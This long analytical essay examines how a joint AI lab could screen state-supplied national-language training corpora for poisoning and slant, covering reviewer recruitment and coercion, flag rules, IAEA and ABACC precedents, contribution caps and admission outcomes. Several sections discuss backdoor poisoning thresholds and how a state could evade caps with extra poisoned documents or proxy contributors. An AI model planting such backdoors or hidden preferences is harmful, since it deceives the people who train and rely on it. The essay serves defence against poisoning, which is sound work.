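Translation and search software can reduce what a joint lab has to read, but fluent readers still have to check doubtful passages. Most people fluent in a national language are citizens of the contributing state, so the lab has to recruit from the minority who are not. These readers may misjudge the text for different reasons, so a mixed team can be more reliable than any one of its members. The partners need to agree on the team's rules before anyone reads a document, because afterwards each partner will know which rules favor it.

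### Where the readers would come from

Nationals of another state that shares the language are the easiest to find, and they usually have no family within the contributing state's reach. Their usage may differ from the contributing state's in ways they do not notice, and their own government may want the corpus to fail. A lab can reduce the risk of interference from that government by hiring these readers directly instead of borrowing its civil servants.

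Emigrants are often the only outsiders who know how a border police station writes, or what a slogan meant to the people who heard it. Some left because the government jailed them or took their land, and they may see malice in routine prose. Others have lost touch with current usage, and their children may not read the language well. The most serious difficulty is that the contributing state may still be able to put pressure on them through their relatives.

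Academic specialists can often tell a forged decree from a real one, and they risk their reputations if they approve obvious falsehoods. But there are few of them, and many depend on the contributing state for visas and access to archives, though retired scholars have less to lose.

The contributing state's own reviewers should join the team to explain the text, but without a vote. They may be the only people who know, for example, that a particular office took over deportation orders in 2011, which could explain why a genuine document looks forged. The lab can test an explanation by asking for the decree that moved the responsibility, or for older documents with the same usage. Outside readers should record their judgement before they hear the explanation, because people tend to interpret a text to fit a plausible explanation they have just heard. Similarly, the model safeguards agreement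 of the IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, allows a state to send representatives to accompany inspectors, as long as they do not delay or impede the work.

### Pressure on relatives at home

There is strong evidence that governments pressure emigrants through their families. In 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its media partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted for criticising the government. Half said that officers had intimidated and questioned relatives at home. The interviewees had attracted attention by speaking out, so this proportion is weak evidence about emigrants in general. A 2013 presentation for security officers in Xinjiang lists "emotional influence of kinship" among its methods, and the interviewees described similar treatment. According to court records, the authorities have also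 forced or lured emigrants into spying on one another, which matters to a lab that recruits from a small community. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called such allegations groundless.

The staff of BBC Persian are a closer parallel, since they do skilled work in their own language for a foreign institution. *Threats to BBC News Persian journalists continuing* (2025), from the broadcasters' association AIB, carries a BBC statement describing a surge of interrogations, travel bans and passport confiscations against the journalists' families in Iran. The BBC's director-general called these acts "designed to exploit family ties as a means of coercion", as Iran International's *BBC accuses Iran of escalating intimidation of Persian service journalists* (2025) reports. The pressure also reached partners' families, former employees and the families of freelancers, according to Doughty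 Street Chambers' *BBC World Service files urgent appeal to UN over alarming escalation*, so a lab could not protect its readers by keeping them on short contracts.

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, count at least 54 governments that have tried to silence dissidents abroad, and 1,375 incidents between 2014 and 2025. Their database, kept by the democracy organisation Freedom House, covers direct physical acts such as detention, deportation and assault, so it would not include a police visit to a reader's mother.

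A reviewer is easier to coerce than an official with access to secrets, because the reviewer only has to say nothing, while the official has to copy something or pass it on. A document approved out of fear also looks the same as one approved through carelessness.

The lab can partly check readers by comparing how many documents each one flags. Suppose ten outside readers share a random sample of 26,000 documents, or 1% of the corpus in the worked example. With two readers to each document, each person reads 5,200. If readers wrongly flag 2% of clean documents, each should flag about 104, so a reader who flags none or 1,500 would stand out. An informer could imitate the normal rate by flagging harmless documents, so the lab should also score each reader separately on test documents.

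### What vetting can and cannot do

Governments that employ linguists have faced a version of this problem for decades. In *Clearance Applicants with Foreign Ties to Russia and China Anticipate More Issues* (2022), published on the US security-clearance recruitment site ClearanceJobs, the lawyer Sean Bigley described the usual fear that Beijing might threaten to jail an applicant's parents or seize family property unless the applicant handed over information. He added that the likelihood of such threats differs greatly between countries.

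US agencies have moved back and forth on employing people with foreign ties. An older ClearanceJobs article describes a rule that let intelligence agencies overlook certain foreign ties only with a waiver from a senior official. By 2008, officials were changing their hiring policy to admit first- and second-generation Americans because they needed people who knew foreign languages and cultures. The FBI hired many such people after the September 2001 attacks and then watched them more closely than their colleagues. Nawaguna reported for Reuters in 2015 that employees with language skills and relatives or friends abroad faced more frequent interviews, polygraph tests and reviews of their travel, messages and file downloads.

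Vetting of this kind can drive away the people an agency needs. A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs describes foreign-born linguists who had risked their lives alongside US troops, then struggled to get clearance for the same job because they had family in Iraq or Afghanistan. *Recruiting and Clearing Personnel with Foreign Ties* (2022), published by INSA, an association of US intelligence professionals, warns that investigators may make biased assumptions about candidates with foreign ties. It recommends considering how much the particular government is known to exploit its emigrants, and continuing to check on people after hiring them.

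Individual assessment can clear someone whom a blanket rule would exclude. In *ISCR Case No. 18-02707* (Benson, 2019), a US Defense Department judge granted an applicant eligibility after finding that he had answered the concerns about his relatives and a friend in Somalia. A single ruling cannot show how often such judgements turn out well, and language work was not the deciding issue in this case.

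A joint lab has no security service of its own, and any partner that did the vetting would acquire a file on every reader. The lab would do better to ask readers itself, every few months, which of their relatives live in the contributing state and whether those relatives hold public jobs there. It should not expect readers to report threats. Most of the people ICIJ interviewed had not reported threats to the authorities in the countries where they lived, because they feared retaliation or doubted that anyone could help. The lab could instead let any reader withdraw at any time, on full pay and without giving a reason, then have someone else reread everything that reader had approved and keep any flags the reader had raised.

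### Who may object to a reader

The IAEA's model agreement lets states reject individual inspectors. The agency's Director General sends the state each candidate's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. It can also object at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose someone else. If a state refuses so many inspectors that it impedes inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, on which member states sit.

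Iran showed how much damage a state can do within these rules when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors in September 2023, about a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country. Grossi (2023), the head of the agency, condemned the move in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Dawn (2023) quoted a diplomat as saying that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that the team already had no American or British ones. That same week, those four countries had led a call at the agency's board for Iran to cooperate.

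Letting states reject reviewers, as they can reject IAEA inspectors, would do more harm in a joint lab. The IAEA can train another engineer in enrichment technology, but a lab can't train someone to replace a reader who grew up speaking a border dialect. If only ten suitable people exist, a state that rejected three would permanently weaken the review. A lab could limit objections to stated grounds, such as a reader's job with a rival government or a personal claim against the ministry that supplied the text, but should never accept nationality alone. The state would have to object before reading begins, and an official from a partner with no stake in the dispute would decide.

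Another feature of the IAEA rule is dangerous here, because a state must know readers' names to object to them. An emigrant with parents in the contributing state would have reason to refuse the job. The lab could name foreign scholars and other readers whom the state cannot easily reach, and describe emigrants only in general terms, such as "left within the last ten years, knows police documents". Even that might identify someone in a pool of ten. The contributing state could fairly complain about being judged by anonymous readers, and the lab could partly address this by showing it each anonymous reader's flag rate and test results.

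Other parts of the review should also be blind. Readers should not see one another's verdicts before giving their own. The state needs to know which passages raised doubts so that it can explain them, but not which readers raised those doubts. The text's origin is harder to hide, but the lab can mix in documents in the same language from independent sources, such as émigré newspapers. A reader who assumes the worst of the contributing state will sometimes flag these documents too, which can reveal the bias.

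Where the reviewers work also matters. The IAEA agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors examine it. A ministry might want the same arrangement for its archive, but an emigrant reader could not safely visit. A reading room in a third country would protect both the documents and the reader.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

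Since 1992, the rivals Brazil and Argentina have openly inspected each other's nuclear sites through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites, and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country nominates its inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. The inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for individual missions. In 2024, it called up 27 of 53 Brazilian inspectors and 28 of 47 Argentine ones and carried out 112 inspections, many of them jointly with the IAEA. ABACC reports that the number rose to 119 in 2025.

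This inspection system relies on each side wanting to catch the other, and on each knowing that unreasonable accusations will invite the same in return, so nobody expects the inspectors to be neutral. Two partners in a joint lab could adopt the arrangement directly if their people can read each other's languages, but in many pairs at least one side cannot. For example, Icelanders learn Danish at school but few Danes can read Icelandic, so Iceland could scrutinize Denmark's corpus closely while Denmark could not do the same to Iceland's.

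Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence to settle disagreements. In 2024, ABACC's staff took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis. A uranium sample gives much the same result whoever measures it, but two honest reviewers may disagree about how to read a euphemism in a corpus.

The precedent is also limited because the two countries were already cooperating when they agreed to mutual inspection. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) places the agency's creation at the end of a rapprochement that began in the 1980s. A document circulated at the United Nations praises their reciprocal inspections as a mechanism with "no parallel in the world", which also means that no other pair of rivals has copied them.

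### What a single objection should trigger

Suppose that two outside readers and one reader from the contributing state all read a document. Each outside reader notices a visible fault 60% of the time, independently of the other, and the state's reader never reports one. If a single flag sends the document on for closer study, a faulty document escapes only when both outside readers miss it. The team catches

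1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

If the team needs a majority of three, both outside readers must flag the document, because the third vote never comes. The team then catches

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%,

which is worse than one outside reader working alone. Now suppose that each outside reader wrongly flags 2% of clean documents. The single-flag rule sends on 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4% of them, and the majority rule 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

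The table adds a team of three outside readers, joined by the state's reviewer, who can explain but not vote. The last column shows the detection rate if the contributing state secretly controls one outside reader, who then reports nothing.

| Team and rule | Faulty documents sent on | Clean documents sent on | Faulty documents sent on if the state controls one outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside readers and the state's reader, any flag | 84% | 4.0% | 60% |
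| Two outside readers and the state's reader, majority | 36% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Three outside readers, any flag | 94% | 5.9% | 84% |
| Three outside readers, majority | 65% | 0.1% | 36% |

With two outside readers and majority voting, a state that controls one of them can block every objection. Under the single-flag rule, the team loses only that reader's own work. Random pairing limits the damage further. If one of the ten readers is an informer, that person is in a fifth of the pairs, and the average detection rate falls only from 84% to about 79%.

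The single-flag rule takes more work, but a manageable amount in a sample. Of the 26,000 sampled documents, it would wrongly send about 1,030 for further review, compared with about 10 under the majority rule. At half an hour each, the 1,030 would take 515 hours, or about 52 hours for each of ten readers. If the corpus held 260 poisoned documents with visible faults, the chance of flagging at least one would be 89% under the single-flag rule and 61% under the majority rule. Both percentages are probably too high, since misses tend to repeat from one document to the next.

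Two readers may also miss the same things. Suppose half of all faults are easy, and each reader catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reader catches 30%. Each reader still catches 60% overall, but a pair working under the single-flag rule catches only 75%. This is a good reason to pair an emigrant with a foreign scholar rather than with another emigrant who left in the same year, since a fault that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

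Hostile readers are a bigger problem for the single-flag rule than frightened ones. A reader who flags 30% of clean documents would alone multiply the second-stage work. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) had participants rate 40 texts, including five inoffensive control items, and excluded anyone who got even one of the five wrong. A lab could screen its readers the same way with weather reports and bus timetables, though with ten readers it could hardly dismiss someone over one mistake.

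Excluding raters who often disagree with the others is another common screen that could do harm. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which compares accounts of wars across Wikipedia's language editions, measured how often each rater disagreed with both of the others and excluded one whose rate was unusually high. This makes sense when the majority is usually right, but in a joint lab the reader who often disagrees may be the only one from the border region.

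A flag should therefore have minor consequences and not be treated as an accusation. The lab would hold the flagged document out of training, send it to new readers with the suspect passage marked, and search the corpus for similar wording. If the readers could not agree, the lab would leave the document out. The lab needs less proof than a court does, because a conviction harms the accused, while removing one document in 2.6 million has almost no effect on the model. Even if the lab dropped every document that the single-flag rule wrongly caught, the state would lose only about 4% of its contribution.

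Deletions may not fall evenly across subjects. If outside readers flag mostly border history, the deletions will tilt the corpus towards the partners' version of it. The lab should count removals by subject and show the figures to every partner. On disputed subjects, it could also require two fresh readers to confirm a fault before removing anything.

Partners will still disagree about the rules, and the IAEA agreement has a workable way to settle disputes. Each side names an arbitrator, and the two choose a third as chair. If an arbitrator has not been named within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. A decision needs two of the three votes and binds both sides. The only matter that cannot go to arbitration is a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. A joint lab could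 make a similar exception. Arbitrators who do not know the language can decide whether a state misused its right to object, but they should not overrule the readers on what a text means.

### Telling poison from a national point of view

A school history book in the corpus might teach that a river valley has always belonged to the contributing state. If a reader from the other side of the river flags this, the state's reviewer might reply that every child in the country learned it, which may well be true. Both can be right, because a disputed claim can also be standard teaching in that country's schools.

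Nationality affects how people judge a text. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people in several countries labelled the same English posts as hateful or not. Raters from closely related countries agreed more than randomly formed groups did, and raters from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less. Those posts were not state documents, and hate speech is not the same as political slant. Even so, a lab should expect readers from distant countries to flag more of an honest corpus than neighbours would, so the result of a vote on the same corpus could depend on whom the lab hired.

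Trained people with similar backgrounds disagree too. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers experienced in this work marked biased words in short extracts from American news. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa, was 0.47. One of them marked "on abortion rights" as biased, but after discussion the three agreed to mark "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling" instead. Agreement was higher in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), where three other researchers judged whole texts about the Israel conflict and reached a kappa between 0.65 and 0.68. They still needed weekly meetings to discuss borderline cases.

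Strict written rules can help reviewers agree. *HateDay* (2024) told its 36 raters, three for each language or country, to follow detailed guidelines instead of their own feelings, and trained them on 100 posts each. All three raters agreed on 93.4% of tweets. But the tweets represented an ordinary day on Twitter, which includes many harmless posts that are easy to agree on.

Some distinctions may be too hard for any rule to settle. The raters for *SWARM* (2026) looked for Russian propaganda in search results in nine languages, working from English machine translations. They had trouble separating texts that mention a propaganda claim from texts that endorse it. AI models had the same trouble, so the researchers called the boundary "intrinsically hard" rather than blaming their instructions. This problem will be common in a national-language corpus, since a newspaper that reports a minister's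 claim about the valley does not necessarily endorse it.

A lab should therefore not ask its readers whether a document is biased or whether someone meant harm. It can ask narrower questions that other people can check:

- Does the document contradict a record that outsiders can consult, such as a treaty or a census?
- Does any passage have no purpose for the people the document was supposedly written for?
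- Does it match a copy that existed before the state joined the lab?

Comparing a document with an older copy held abroad is a better way to detect planted text than studying its wording. Suppose a history book in the corpus contains a suspect sentence about a valley. If a foreign library's 2009 edition has the same sentence, nobody wrote it to corrupt a model that did not yet exist. If the library's copy lacks it, the state needs to explain the difference. Reviewers can't run this test on most police files, which have no copy abroad, and it won't detect a slanted corpus assembled entirely from genuine old documents.

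A genuine document with a strong national view should normally pass review. Removing it would offend an honest partner and do little to reduce slant, which comes from the mix of documents. The partners can adjust that mix without judging anyone's intent.

Readers also need a way to say that they cannot tell. In the hate speech study, about 3% to 7% of the raw answers were "I don't know". *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language across world regions, let raters answer that they did not understand a message. Men and people aged 50 or younger were generally less likely to give that answer, perhaps because they understood more or were less willing to admit confusion. A lab can check whether its readers understand by asking them to explain a few passages in their own words.

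Nuclear inspectors report when they cannot reach a conclusion. War has kept the IAEA out of most Iranian sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency was neither accusing Iran of building a bomb nor clearing it. A review team could be equally candid by marking a border police archive "could not judge", and its partners should not then count those documents as approved.

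## Capping what one state may supply

When reviewers have to mark part of a corpus "could not judge", a joint lab can still limit that text's influence on the model with a contribution cap, which is the largest share of the training text that one state may supply. The lab can apply a cap without fluent readers, which makes it attractive for the languages that are hardest to review, but its effect depends heavily on how the lab measures the share.

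### The whole corpus, the language or a topic

In the worked example, the state supplies 2.6 billion of the joint corpus's 260 billion tokens. That is exactly 1%, so a cap of 1% of the whole corpus would not reduce the state's contribution, which would still make up about 90% of the corpus's text in the national language.

A cap on the state's share of its own language has much more effect. If the other contributors supply T tokens in the language and the cap is c, the state may supply at most

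T × c / (1 − c).

With T at 0.3 billion and a cap of 50%, the state's contribution falls from 2.6 billion tokens to the limit of 0.3 billion. The total text in the language falls by about 79%, from 2.9 billion tokens to 0.6 billion.

| Cap within the language | Most the state may supply | All text in the language | Text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 billion, more than it offers | 2.9 billion | none |
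| 80% | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 48% |
| 50% | 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 79% |
| 25% | 0.1 billion | 0.4 billion | 86% |

Lowering the cap from 90% to 80% removes almost half the text because there is so little outside text. Each token that other contributors add allows the state to supply one more under a 50% cap and four more under an 80% cap.

The lab could instead cap the state's share of the text on particular topics. In the earlier example, the state supplied 26,000 documents on a border dispute and everyone else supplied 3,000. A 50% cap on that topic would remove 23,000 of the state's documents, or less than 1% of its contribution. Official wording seems to cluster by topic, as Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web text about political leaders and institutions.

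Topic caps require an agreed list of topics and a way of sorting documents into them. A word search would miss a geography primer that draws the border in the state's favour without mentioning a dispute. The state has an interest in defining topics narrowly and its neighbour in defining them widely, so the partners should settle the definitions before anyone delivers text.

Any cap removes true statements along with false ones. A health ministry is usually the best authority on its own vaccination schedule, and replacing its documents with foreign ones would make the model's answers worse. This is a good reason to limit topic caps to subjects the partners dispute.

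### Why the model may train on more than the state supplied

Developers seldom train on languages in the proportions in which they collected them, because English would crowd out nearly everything else. They usually go over the text of small languages several times. A state's effective share takes this into account:

(state's tokens after filtering × number of passes) / (all tokens in training, counting every pass).

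One common scheme, UniMax, aims to give each language the same number of training tokens but limits how often the model may repeat a small language's text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used it to train models on about 420 languages. English got 5% of the training text and about 50 other languages got 1.42% each, so Icelandic had the same weight as Chinese. Turkmen, with far less text to repeat, got 0.11%.

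Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, used another common method, which weights each language by its amount of text raised to the power 0.3. A language with a thousandth of another's text then gets about an eighth as many training tokens, since 0.001^0.3 is about 0.13. They trained on up to 200 languages, many of which had little text, so the models saw the same documents repeatedly.

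Repeating a language's text can raise its share of the training data. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) adapted small English models to twelve languages, with at most six passes over any text. Repetition increased Icelandic from 4.3 billion tokens to 25.8 billion and Southern Pashto from 850 million to 5.1 billion, while Persian stayed at 60.5 billion. Icelandic rose from about 2% of the collected text in the twelve languages to nearly 8% of what the multilingual models trained on.

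Suppose the joint lab makes five passes over the national-language text in the worked example and one over everything else. The state's 2.6 billion tokens become 13 billion out of about 272 billion, an effective share of 4.8%. The state could therefore meet a 1% cap on delivery and still have almost five times that share in training. To hold the effective share to 1%, the lab could accept only about 0.5 billion of the state's tokens.

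Researchers disagree on how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a study from Apple, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that many developers treat four passes as the practical limit, a figure from experiments that repeated all the training text. In more than 2,000 runs, the researchers mixed a small amount of text, such as German, with English text that never repeated. The best results came at up to 15 to 20 passes over the smaller text.

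The best weight for the small language varied too. For 50 million tokens of German, it was 9.5% of training for a model with 101 million parameters but 1.9% for one with 539 million. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) gives 2.5% as the best weight for a scarce language in its experiments, with the rest in English. All these models are small, so a lab would have to find the right weight for its own model. Partners therefore cannot work out a state's effective share until they have fixed the model size and training plan.

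Filtering also changes the state's share. Godey and colleagues selected text for their French-English models with a classifier trained to rate documents on qualities such as clarity, grammar and organisation. They found that such filters tend to give very high scores to leaked test questions, which raises those questions' share of the training text. Official prose would probably score well too, and emigrant forum posts badly. If a filter kept 90% of the state's text and 40% of everyone else's in the worked example, the state's share of its language would rise from about 90% to 95%.

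For their English text, the same team removed duplicates and then repeated the surviving documents in proportion to their original number of copies. They did this to recover valuable material, since people tend to copy what they find useful. If a ministry placed the same article in fifty newspapers, this method would multiply the ministry's text, while removing duplicates alone would reduce it to one copy.

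The timing of the text matters because models tend to better retain text from later in training. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes training on 5.1 trillion tokens in four stages and raising the share of medium-resource languages part-way through. If a joint lab saved the whole national-language contribution for the last tenth of training, a state with 1% of the corpus would supply 10% of that stage. The partners could therefore apply the cap to the state's largest effective share in any stage. The lab can calculate this share from the training plan and check it against the training logs afterwards.

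### What a cap does to each kind of poison

A cap is a poor defence against a backdoor. In the worked example, the 250 poisoned documents contain 250,000 tokens, or about 0.0001% of the corpus. A cap low enough to exclude them would limit the state to roughly two novels' worth of text, which is little different from refusing the contribution. Any cap should count tokens rather than documents, because documents can be any length.

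The 50% cap within the language does better, provided the lab chooses which documents to keep. If it keeps a random 11.5% of the state's documents, about 29 of 250 poisoned ones remain, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Anthropic's experiments. But a state that expects the cut could supply about 2,170 poisoned documents, fewer than one in a thousand of its total, so that about 250 remain after the draw.

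If the state chooses which documents to keep, all 250 can stay. It could also keep all 26,000 of its documents on the border dispute, since the cap is 300,000. The state should therefore deliver everything, and the lab should then draw the sample by a method that no partner can predict, such as a public lottery.

| Rule | Text left in the language | State's share of documents on the border dispute | Poisoned documents left, out of 250 |
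|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, or 1% of the whole corpus | 2.9 billion tokens | 90% | 250 |
| 50% of the language, lab draws at random | 0.6 billion | 50% | about 29 |
| 50% of the language, state chooses | 0.6 billion | up to 90% | up to 250 |
| 50% of the border topic | 2.88 billion | 50% | 250, if they are on other subjects |

Repeating the capped data can undo part of the cap's benefit. After the 50% cap, the lab may want to train on the remaining 0.6 billion tokens five times, so that the language keeps about its old share of training. The model would then process poisoned documents about 145 times, because each of the 29 would appear five times. In the two largest models that Anthropic describes, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Those documents were all distinct, and repeated copies may well have less effect. Until someone tests this, a lab should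 not assume that training on 29 poisoned documents five times is harmless.

A cap also makes the corpus small enough to read in full, though reading catches only visible faults. At three minutes each, the 300,000 remaining documents would take 15,000 hours, so the ten outside readers in the earlier example could finish in about ten months instead of more than seven years. If each reader notices a visible fault 60% of the time, one complete reading would find about 150 of 250 poisoned documents, and the first few would be reason enough to stop.

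A cap counters slant by directly changing the balance of text on a subject, which seems to be what matters. In the simple model used earlier, the chance of a slanted answer on the border dispute falls from about 90% to 50%, whether the lab caps the whole language by random draw or only the topic. The topic cap keeps more than 99% of the language's text.

The experimental support for that estimate is indirect. Waight and colleagues shifted a model's answers with far fewer scripted documents than the 300,000 a capped state could still supply, but that model had been trained on little other Chinese text. A cap helps only if the remaining text gives a different account.

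A cap may do less against planted preferences, such as favoring one company over its rival. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, the effect of planting such preferences levelled off at high doses, so if a state plants far more than it needs, a cap would weaken the effect only a little.

A cap may help more against poisoning that reviewers cannot detect by reading the text. It might weaken the kind that Draganov and colleagues studied, which depends on the poisoned text's share of the training data, though their evidence comes from fine-tuning data.

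### What speakers of the language lose

A 79% cut would hurt the people the model is meant to serve. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which compares how well models solve school mathematics problems in different languages, can be used to estimate the damage. It measures performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Each doubling of a language's web pages is associated with a gain of 0.25, and each doubling of the model's size with a gain of 0.99.

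Cutting the text from 2.9 billion to 0.6 billion tokens halves it about 2.3 times, which would lower the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.57. A model that had answered 70% of the questions correctly would then answer about 57% correctly. A model would have to be about one and a half times as large to make up the loss.

This estimate is rough because the relationship comes from comparing languages that differ in many ways, not from removing text from one of them. It may also understate the harm. A larger model can transfer mathematical skill from English, but if no English text explains how the state's courts work or what people call the villages on the border, the model can't learn those things from English.

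Text in other languages can replace some of the missing text. Longpre and colleagues found in their experiments that a developer who quadrupled the number of languages and made the model 1.4 times as large could use 32% less text in each language without reducing performance in any of them. Languages that share a script helped each other most. But the 50% cap removes four-fifths of the text, which is much more than 32%.

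A model trained under the cap would probably still learn basic grammar. Glocker and colleagues had only 230 million tokens of Faroese, not counting repeats, fewer than the 0.6 billion left in the worked example. But their small adapted models did about as well as general models with 4 billion parameters, or better, at telling grammatical Faroese sentences from ungrammatical ones. The capped model may therefore write the national language correctly but know much less about the country.

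Careful selection might make a small amount of text go further. *UberWeb* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that sells this kind of selection, describes models that used about 6 billion tokens per language in a training run of 1 trillion tokens. By the company's estimate, Llama 3.2 used 8% of its 9 trillion training tokens for seven languages, or about 100 billion each. Even 6 billion is ten times what the cap would leave here, and selecting the best documents would mean giving up the random draw that protects against the state choosing which documents are used.

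There is a gentler option, which is to repeat the outside text instead of deleting the state's. Nine passes over the 0.3 billion outside tokens make 2.7 billion, so the state's effective share of its language would fall to about 49% with nothing removed. Repeated text is worth less than fresh text, however. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of r passes over D tokens as

D × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))],

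where r₁ is a number fitted to the experiments that sets how quickly extra passes lose their value. If r₁ were 5 (an invented figure), nine passes over 0.3 billion tokens would be worth about 1.5 billion fresh ones. The formula predicts how well a model learns a kind of text, not which side of a dispute it favours, so the effect on slant is unknown. Reweighting would also leave every poisoned document in place.

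The lab should report results for the capped language separately, whichever method it uses. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from a few languages to many and found that restoring average quality still left many of the original languages worse off.

### Unequal treatment and proxies

The same cap affects states very differently. A Spanish-speaking state that supplied 2.6 billion tokens to a lab with 100 billion from other Spanish sources would account for about 2.5% of the Spanish text, so a 50% cap would exclude none of its text. Iceland or Estonia could supply text equally free of poisoning and have most of it excluded. A government in that position could reasonably object that it is being penalized for having a language no other state shares, and it would have less reason to stay in the lab.

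The usual answer is that the risk is unequal too, because outsiders can easily check Spanish text but can hardly check Icelandic text. That justifies some difference in treatment, but probably not excluding four-fifths of a language's text. The lab could soften the cap by exempting documents that outside readers have cleared. Ten full-time readers could read about 350,000 documents a year, enough for the state to roughly double its 0.3 billion tokens in that time. Readers would still miss some faults, and the exemption would not help with archives that outsiders cannot understand.

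A cap also gives a state a reason to send text under other names. Suppose that companies and cultural institutes under its control supply another 0.3 billion tokens in the national language. The apparently independent text then doubles to 0.6 billion, so the 50% cap lets the state itself supply 0.6 billion. One government would then supply 0.9 billion of the 1.2 billion tokens in the language, or 75%, without any contributor breaking the rule. An allied partner state could openly supply text to the same effect.

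The lab should therefore count text by who wrote or controlled it, not by who delivered it. Ownership records help with companies, but private links to a government can be hard to trace. The lab can also search the outside text for runs of five words that appear in the state's contribution, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese web text. A match should lead to a closer look rather than automatic reclassification, since an emigrant newspaper may quote a decree at length to attack it.

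### Other sources of text in the language

Adding independent text is better than deleting the state's, because it lowers the state's share and gives the model more to learn from. A language with few readers abroad may have more text abroad than a web search finds. Research libraries hold printed books and newspapers that nobody has digitised, and foreign broadcasters keep scripts.

Books could add a substantial amount of outside text. At 1.5 tokens per word, a book of 100,000 words has 150,000 tokens, so 6,700 books would supply about 1 billion. The outside text in the worked example would then rise to 1.3 billion tokens, and a 50% cap would let the state supply the same amount. The total would be 2.6 billion tokens, only 10% less than with no cap. A weekly emigrant newspaper with 20,000 words an issue would add much less, about 60 million tokens over forty years.

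Text that libraries acquired before the lab existed is also safe from deliberate planting, but scanning software makes more errors on worn type and unusual spelling, and some languages have changed scripts, as Turkish did in 1928. If the same party has governed for sixty years, old newspapers may contain the same slogans as new ones. Rights holders may refuse permission or be impossible to find.

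Training on imperfect text can work better than repeating a small amount of good text. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the best 1% of a collection of English web pages, repeated many times, with training on a set about ten times as large and slightly lower in quality. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the larger set and 2.80 with the smaller one (lower is better). The result is for English, but a lab with a few hundred clean books and several thousand badly scanned ones should at least test the larger set.

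Emigrant media are most useful on the subjects that a topic cap covers, because they often write about what the government leaves out, but they are rarely neutral on those subjects. If half the documents on the border dispute come from the ministry and half from people it expelled, the model will learn two partisan accounts, and which one it repeats may depend on how the user words the question. The lab can add court records, foreign scholarship and reporting from countries with no stake in the border, most of it in other languages. Translating these sources into the national language would add them to the corpus where the slant is strongest. The machine translator must not have learned its vocabulary from the ministry's texts, or it may reproduce their slant.

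## Deciding whether to admit a corpus, and checking the model afterwards

After a joint lab has graded its readers, measured what they miss and worked out a cap, it must still tell the contributing state whether it will admit the corpus. Few corpora will be provably clean or visibly corrupt, so a plain yes or no would waste most of that work. The lab needs outcomes in between, and the partners need to agree on the evidence for each.

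### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | Evidence it needs | Risk left in the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Outside readers judged a random sample, and test documents show that they catch each kind of visible fault often enough. The state does not dominate any disputed subject. | A backdoor with an ordinary-looking trigger |
| Admit under a cap | The same evidence from readers, but the state supplies most of the text on a disputed subject | The same backdoor, and some slant |
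| Admit only an English translation | The text is useful for its facts rather than its language, and fluent readers confirmed a sample of the translations | Open claims, now in English |
| Keep for a separate model or a stage that the lab can undo | Nobody outside the state can judge the text, but nothing suggests tampering | None, as long as the separate model's output stays out of later training |
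| Refuse | Readers confirmed a planted fault that the state cannot explain, or the state will not hand over the text | None from this text |

To keep a state's corpus separate, the lab finishes the shared model without it, saves that model, and trains a copy further on the corpus. It could instead train a small set of added weights that any partner can switch off. Zamir and colleagues got good results when they adapted existing models to Chichewa and Māori, which suggests that speakers of the language might not lose much. The lab has to separate the corpus before training because developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular training text later without damaging the model, as Waight and colleagues note, citing earlier research.

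The separation fails if the copy's answers become training data for the shared model. Draganov and colleagues found that a preference passed from one model to others, including models from different developers, through short answers that did not appear to mention it. Their results also weaken the case for admitting only a translation. Having another model paraphrase every training example usually made the preference weaker but rarely removed it. They did not test translation, which changes a text more than paraphrasing does.

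A clean review lowers suspicion only to the extent that the reviewers were likely to catch a planted fault. In the earlier example, suspicion fell from 5% to about 2% because readers would have caught a fault 60% of the time. If they barely understood the text and would have caught it 5% of the time, suspicion would fall only to 4.8%.

Suspicions also add up across contributors. If ten states each supply a corpus with a 2% chance of poisoning, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is poisoned is

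1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

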